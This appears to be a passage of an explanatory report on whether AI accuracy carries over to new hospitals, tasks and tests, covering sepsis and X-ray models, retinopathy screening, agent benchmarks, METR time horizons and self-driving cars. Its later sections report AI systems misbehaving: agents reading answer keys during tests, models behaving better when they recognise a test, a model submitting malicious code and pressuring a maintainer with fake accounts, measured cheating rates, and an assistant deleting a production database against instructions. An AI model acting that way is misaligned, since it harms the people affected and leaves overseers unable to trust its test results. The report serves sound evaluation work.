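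In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. They used one definition of sepsis for all 227,091 visits.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
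|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. These figures were a fair guide to average performance but understated how much it varied. The new version performed better than the old one at all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

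The alert threshold varied even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

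Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. About 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. The hospitals had different operational profiles, in the terms used for robotaxis.

The results also depended on hospital routines. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. Counting these cases as missed lowers the share caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could raise this adjusted share by running blood tests faster, without changing the model.

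Another sepsis model kept its accuracy at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied a model from Duke University's health system to past records from four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, which they describe as little variation. This fits the idea that sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments, although all four belonged to one health system.

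A model's alerts can also distort later tests of its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. The model can then appear right because the doctor responded to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The choice of sepsis definition can matter more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the second version's measured accuracy varied substantially with the definition, even within one health system.

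### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A model can score well by learning a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

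| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. Its high combined score, which makes it seem far better than the other networks, came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's images and 1% of the NIH's. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about three quarters of the time. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, therefore reaches an AUC of 0.861.

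Networks can easily learn to identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of scanner helped to predict it.

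Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut's strength by changing how pneumonia cases were split between the two training hospitals. Each training set had the same number of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who tested only at the training hospitals would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

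The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But neither problem explains why a stronger shortcut raised one score so much while the other stayed low.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital and are still dangerous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to identify collapsed lungs by the tube. It could then pass tests at many hospitals but still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

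### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that detects this damage in photographs of the eye with more than 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

The main difficulty was getting photographs that the system would accept. It rejected more than a fifth of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. Beede's *Healthcare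 AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) explains that the team changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records.

The accuracy of a deep learning system that screens for diabetic retinopathy carried over well to nine Thai primary care sites when the photographs were good enough. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) studied 7,651 patients at these sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the photographs. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

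In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated an AI system that had screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy. They checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system recognised 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded four of the 146 severe cases in the sample as moderate, but still referred all 146 to a doctor. By the rule of three, the true share of severe cases it fails to refer could still be as high as about 2%.

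In the Thai and Indian studies that measured detection of sight-threatening disease, the system caught between 90% and 96% of cases. But the training data included images from three Indian sources, so India was not an entirely new domain. Google staff also took part in the Indian study. That study counted only photographs on which three human graders agreed, so it may have left out some of the hardest cases.

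The accuracy figures also exclude photographs that the system rejected. In India it rejected 21% of photographs, while the human graders rejected 13%. Among people over 60, the system rejected about a third, compared with 15% among younger people. A clinic with older patients could therefore have to send many more people to a specialist, even if accuracy on accepted photographs stayed the same.

The system could also have performed poorly at one site without the average showing it. The sample contained only about three severe cases per site, too few to show whether the system worked equally well at all 45 sites.

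### Testing again at each hospital

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good result at one outside hospital cannot settle whether a model works, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards.

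Under one proposal, a hospital first runs the model on its past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, where staff do not see the output, and compares the predictions with what happens to patients. Developers can use these data to adjust the model. The hospital repeats the tests once the model is in use, because patients, equipment and the way staff respond may change.

Youssef and colleagues think this is most needed for models that rely on how a hospital works as well as on patients' biology. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because those places deliver care so differently. The sepsis results support their view, since the same model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

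A medical AI system's accuracy may not carry over even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95% of the clinical measurements studied had a statistically significant link to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38% did in its intensive care unit. Differences in the number of patients could explain some of this gap. Machine learning models maintained their performance across departments better than fixed scoring rules did.

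Youssef and colleagues give no cost for their proposal, but Brant and colleagues call their own monitoring costly. Each quarter, they sampled about 400 photographs across all users of the system, and three specialists graded each photograph. At the rate of severe disease found in India, 400 photographs would include only about 13 usable severe cases. If the system's detection rate fell from 97% to 85%, that quarter's sample would still have a 40% chance of containing no more than one miss.

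Testing sepsis software takes less work per patient because researchers can label cases automatically from hospital records. But estimating a detection rate of about 60% to within five percentage points still takes roughly 370 sepsis cases. The Michigan hospital had that many in about five weeks. A hospital a tenth of its size would need about 11 months, and its patients or the software might change in that time.

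Local tests can also miss a model's shortcuts. A model that uses a shortcut tied to a hospital's scanners can keep passing tests there until the hospital replaces the scanners, while a test elsewhere could expose the shortcut immediately. Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a variety of hospitals for this reason. Silent mode is also hard to use once doctors depend on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

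Adjusting the model at each hospital also leaves every hospital with a slightly different model, so one hospital's results become weaker evidence for the next. Small hospitals then lose the outside evidence they need most. Local testing therefore works better alongside outside testing than in place of it. Small hospitals could also use the methods that give old evidence partial weight, if they had reason to believe that the model would be at least as accurate on their own patients as on those already tested.

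### How the FDA handles updates and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for the whole country rather than hospital by hospital. It has been changing how it regulates AI devices after approval. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing future updates. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance to August 2025.

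These plans make it easier to improve a model or adapt it to new conditions, but even with permission to update a model, someone still has to measure how well it works at a particular hospital. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a broader draft that covers an AI device's whole life, including its risks after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI remains one of the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

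Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but that regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has now awarded a contract to develop such a system. If the system reports results for each hospital, it could reveal the kind of variation that researchers found with sepsis alerts, which a national average could hide.

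The FDA (2026) is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. In August it published a discussion paper asking how to assess their risks, test them before approval and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper, with competing views on how to regulate these devices.

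## Is a general-purpose model that is reliable on tested tasks reliable on others?

Nobody can write a complete operational profile for a general-purpose model, because the company that sells it doesn't know what customers will use it for. They use it to draft contracts, repair software and plan weddings, and they keep inventing new uses. A hospital, by contrast, can test a sepsis model on its own patients because it knows what its staff will use the model for.

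Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, but benchmark makers disagree about which tasks to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and think it is a mistake to choose them by share of the economy. Either rule may suit a particular purpose, but neither matches what a given customer will ask. There are also only about 19 tasks per field. A model that completed all 19 could still fail up to 15% of the time in that field, at 95% confidence.

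The choice of tasks can change which model looks best. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Succeeding every time

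Someone who hands routine work to an agent needs it to succeed every time. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight straight successes, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

However, the attempts may not be independent. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a 43% chance of completing eight different tasks picked at random. But if a customer picks one task at random and repeats it eight times, agent A still has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, while agent B has a 90% chance. The customer can learn from a single trial whether agent B can do that task, but learns little about whether it can do a different one.

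A model that averages 50% on a set of tasks could have an even chance on every task, or it could always succeed on half of them and always fail on the other half. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was close to 50%, yet it would probably complete about a third of the tasks eight times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, it would do so on only 0.4% of them.

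So for a new task of this length, the main uncertainty is which of these groups it belongs to. "Every time" is also imprecise, because METR runs each task only six times. Six successes in six runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An average success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They measured four properties of agents besides accuracy.

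| Property | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent does the same thing when it repeats a task | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Small changes in conditions do little damage | Reworded instructions, renamed data fields, and tools that failed 20% of the time |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its success | Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing |
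| Safety | Rule violations are rare and mild | A language model judged records of the runs |

The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. An agent that passed all 26 could still fail 11% of similar tasks.

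If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic behaviour.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents. This table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability.

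| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The figures support a milder version of Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, so more accurate agents were nearly always more reliable. But ten more percentage points of accuracy went with only about 0.03 more reliability. This is partly because even the weakest agent scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room for improvement on the scale. Agents that always fail also score well on consistency, and the least accurate agent had more consistent outcomes than ten of the other fourteen.

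The separate measurements are more useful for judging how well an agent will do new tasks. Most agents performed well when tools failed, but some were sensitive to wording. The most sensitive kept only 76% of its accuracy when researchers rephrased its instructions without changing their meaning, as new customers are bound to do.

Agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had an AUC of 0.54 for telling its successes from its failures, barely better than guessing. Recent models were better at stating their average success rate, but that doesn't help a customer decide which answers to check.

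An agent's reliability on one of these benchmarks was a poor guide to its reliability on the other. Newer models were moderately more reliable than older ones on τ-bench but hardly more reliable on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured than GAIA's open-ended research. Among the 2026 models the group added, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The general trend remained after the group corrected its consistency formula, which had wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero.

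### Time horizons at higher success levels

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

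Few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. To estimate the horizon for a higher success rate, suppose that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, then

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

Setting the success rate to 99% gives t = T × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5), or about T/69. A 27-hour horizon at 50% success then becomes about 23 minutes at 99%.

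The researcher Toby Ord has noted that this formula follows if a longer task simply has more steps, any of which can go wrong. METR fits a different curve, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. The two curves give different failure rates for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

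| Success rate required | Task length if risk is constant | Task length on METR's average 2025 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds |

METR publishes horizons at 80% success, which allow a partial check. The figures below for the first two models come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR (February 2026).

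| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

All three models failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict, and the gap was largest for the newest model. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so the exact figures for Opus 4.6 have changed. METR also takes its 80% horizons from the fitted curve, so they provide only a limited test.

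*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests a reason for the pattern. In its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, longer tasks were harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changed with length. The 23-minute estimate falls inside this range. If this also holds for current models, a customer who split a 23-minute job into 2-minute pieces would gain little reliability on each piece and would need every piece to succeed.

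The data provide very little evidence about 99% success. For Opus 4.6, assuming a constant risk of failure gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while a METR-style curve through the two February figures gives about nine seconds. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of mistakes in the test, no model can reach 99% at any length. Showing a 99% success rate also takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours.

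Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

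METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. The February figures fit this less well, since the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon grew about two and a half times, although METR had enlarged its task set in between.

### From software to other work

These horizons come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its 2025 comparison, METR used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

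A single weak skill can produce a gap like this. OSWorld, the paper behind one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. People needed a median of about 112 seconds for the benchmark's tasks, and Epoch AI reported that the best systems at the time succeeded on little more than 40% of them. Models have improved since, but a developer who had looked only at the programming results would have badly overestimated how well those earlier models could use a computer.

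Task length does not always predict difficulty. METR found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, and that the price of a freelance programming job barely predicted whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at it. A time horizon can't summarise what a model can do in fields like these.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. In the November 2026 report, METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and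 was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

Agents' success rates can vary widely even within software work at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A team that found these agents fairly dependable for monitoring training would have to redo most of the agents' work on complex inference code.

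Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, on benchmarks and on real work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that the horizon on internal work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on three-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes rather than 12, so they seem to fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would predict.

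Naam's ratios are rough, because they use benchmark horizons projected from Epoch AI's index instead of METR's direct measurements. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. But the gap would still be large even if the estimates were off by a factor of five. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar problem at Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

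*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work. It uses real paid freelance projects and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A client who gave Fable 5.2 three of these projects, chosen at random, would have about a 7% chance of getting three acceptable results.

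### Evidence that broad training helps

Models have nevertheless improved quickly on a wide range of work. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for programming, though from a much lower level. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Such widespread improvement would be surprising if models' skills were limited to the tasks that developers had trained them on.

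In an informal example from *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2 to make something impressive for readers, with almost no further guidance. It produced a video with a twist ending, which he judged close to the work of a human expert. He considers the model as good as most experts at many computer tasks, but with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. Customers may find such gaps harder to anticipate than the obvious mistakes of older models.

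Broad improvement could also come from companies training models on one field after another. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, because their answers are easy to check automatically. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose set-up had not been a focus of such training. The comparison is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark.

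METR's finding of growth in every field has a similar weakness. Researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones. A fairer test would use tasks from a field that no developer had targeted, but companies rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to identify such a field.

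Whichever explanation is right, a better model will probably do better on average at an unfamiliar task, as better image classifiers usually did on new photographs. That is a good reason to try a new model on new work, but it doesn't show that a 99% success rate on tested tasks will carry over. A model can improve from 21% to 41% on unfamiliar projects and still fail at most of them.

### Tests as a domain of their own

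A model may detect differences between a test and ordinary use. The Princeton group found that some file paths in its own GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name, and that agents could access a file with the correct answers. In many cases, agents also went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The group closed these routes before publishing its final results. When an agent looks up the answers to a test, its score doesn't show how it will handle a customer's question that has no answer key.

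Recognising a test may also change how a model behaves. Suppose a model fails in a share f of real cases, but recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then

failure rate in testing = (1 − r) × f

Suppose a model fails on 5% of tasks in real use but never fails when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.5%. A new version that recognised 95% of tests would appear twice as safe, even if it behaved the same in real use.

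This makes it hard to interpret the tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran after an incident in July 2026. In that incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

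*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's later replay of the scenario, in which telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real would suffer, although it may not have believed the testers. When the testers asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers to questions about right and wrong were a poor guide to what it did as an agent.

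Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better because they recognise that the scenario is a test. Testers could compare attack rates in runs where the model did and did not mention a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A more realistic scenario would be stronger evidence, if testers could keep it from harming anyone.

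Even without recognition, behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the two Google models shows that one model's record may be a poor guide to another's, even within the same company.

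These averages can also hide large differences between tasks. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same 4% average as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see far more cheating from the first model.

Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past requests from users. These requests contain fewer signs of a test, and their mix roughly matches real use, so the developer doesn't have to guess how common each kind of request is. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks have the same advantage, because the work was real. Replays are harder to arrange for agents, since the developer has to simulate the websites, files and people that the original agent dealt with, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal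 that it's a test.

Replayed requests still come from past users. If few of them came from law firms, the failure rate for law firms could be far above the average. Forecasting methods can use such results to estimate the rates of rarer failures, but one method's forecasts have already proved too optimistic on real users' prompts.

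## What does the slow spread of self-driving cars imply for general-purpose AI?

Self-driving cars took more than 30 years to get from early demonstrations to a public service without drivers. Several researchers expect general-purpose AI to spread slowly too, at least in work where mistakes are costly. Their argument has three premises about driving:

- Demonstrations came many years before dependable service.
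- Each further "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) took about as much work as the one before.
- Each new place needed new validation.

If general-purpose models face the same difficulties, an impressive demonstration is little help in predicting when people will be able to rely on them.

### Who argues from driving to AI

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that reliability improves slowly, in a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto that seemed perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. By his rough count, Tesla then gained two or three nines in his five years there. He expects similarly slow progress in software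 where a mistake could expose millions of people's personal data, but not in "vibe coding", casual programming where little depends on the result.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the slow progress of self-driving cars to a slow feedback loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the car. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this problem for agents that book travel or serve customers. They also think many organisations will have to go through the loop separately, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and it may not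 want to share its data.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that language models share the faults of driving software because both make statistical guesses based on training data. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus after its software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Cummings warned that a fleet could have similar trouble after moving to a city with different buses. Waymo's record gives this warning limited support, since its injury crash rate varied little between cities and the company traced its school bus violations to a software update. Those violations better fit another of her lessons, that maintaining an AI system is as important as creating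 it.

In 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks applied the argument to artificial general intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years. Brooks used that forecast to temper hopes for far more general machines.

### Does every nine take the same work?

Karpathy's figures imply that each nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in failures, took Tesla 20 to 30 months. METR estimated in 2025 that the time between failures of Tesla's driving software was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about five and a half years. Karpathy was unsure of his count of nines, and the two estimates may cover different periods and kinds of failure. So even Tesla's pace is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

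By the rule of three, proving each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes ten times as many failure-free trials as proving the last. A company can prove new nines at a steady pace only if its total number of trials grows tenfold for each one. Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) reported in May that half of Waymo's 20 million driverless rides had taken place in the previous seven months. If the total kept doubling every seven months, it would grow tenfold in about two years. Trials of a popular language model can accumulate much faster, but someone still has to find out which answers were wrong.

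METR's comparison also covered software and reasoning tasks, where time horizons were doubling every two to six months, about 3 to 10 times as fast as Tesla's progress. But a longer 50% horizon doesn't translate directly into nines. The simplest conversion assumes a constant risk of failure, as Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If the horizon grows tenfold, the failure rate on a short task falls to a tenth, which adds one nine. With a doubling every four months, a tenfold increase would take about 13 months.

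Ord has since changed his mind. After a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as an agent works, so agents do worse on short tasks than his model predicted. Hamilton's approach adds one number, K, to the formula:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/T)^K)

Here T is the 50% horizon. If K is 1, the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, and if K is less than 1, the risk is highest in the early minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a K of about 0.7. Cutting failures on short tasks to a tenth would then require a horizon about 26 times as long, which would take 19 months at the same pace. The February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a K of only 0.43,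 so the same reduction would require a 200-fold increase, which would take about two and a half years.

These conversions are rough, but they show that models could be improving much faster than cars on long tasks while adding nines of reliability on short tasks at about the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

### Checking, retrying and undoing

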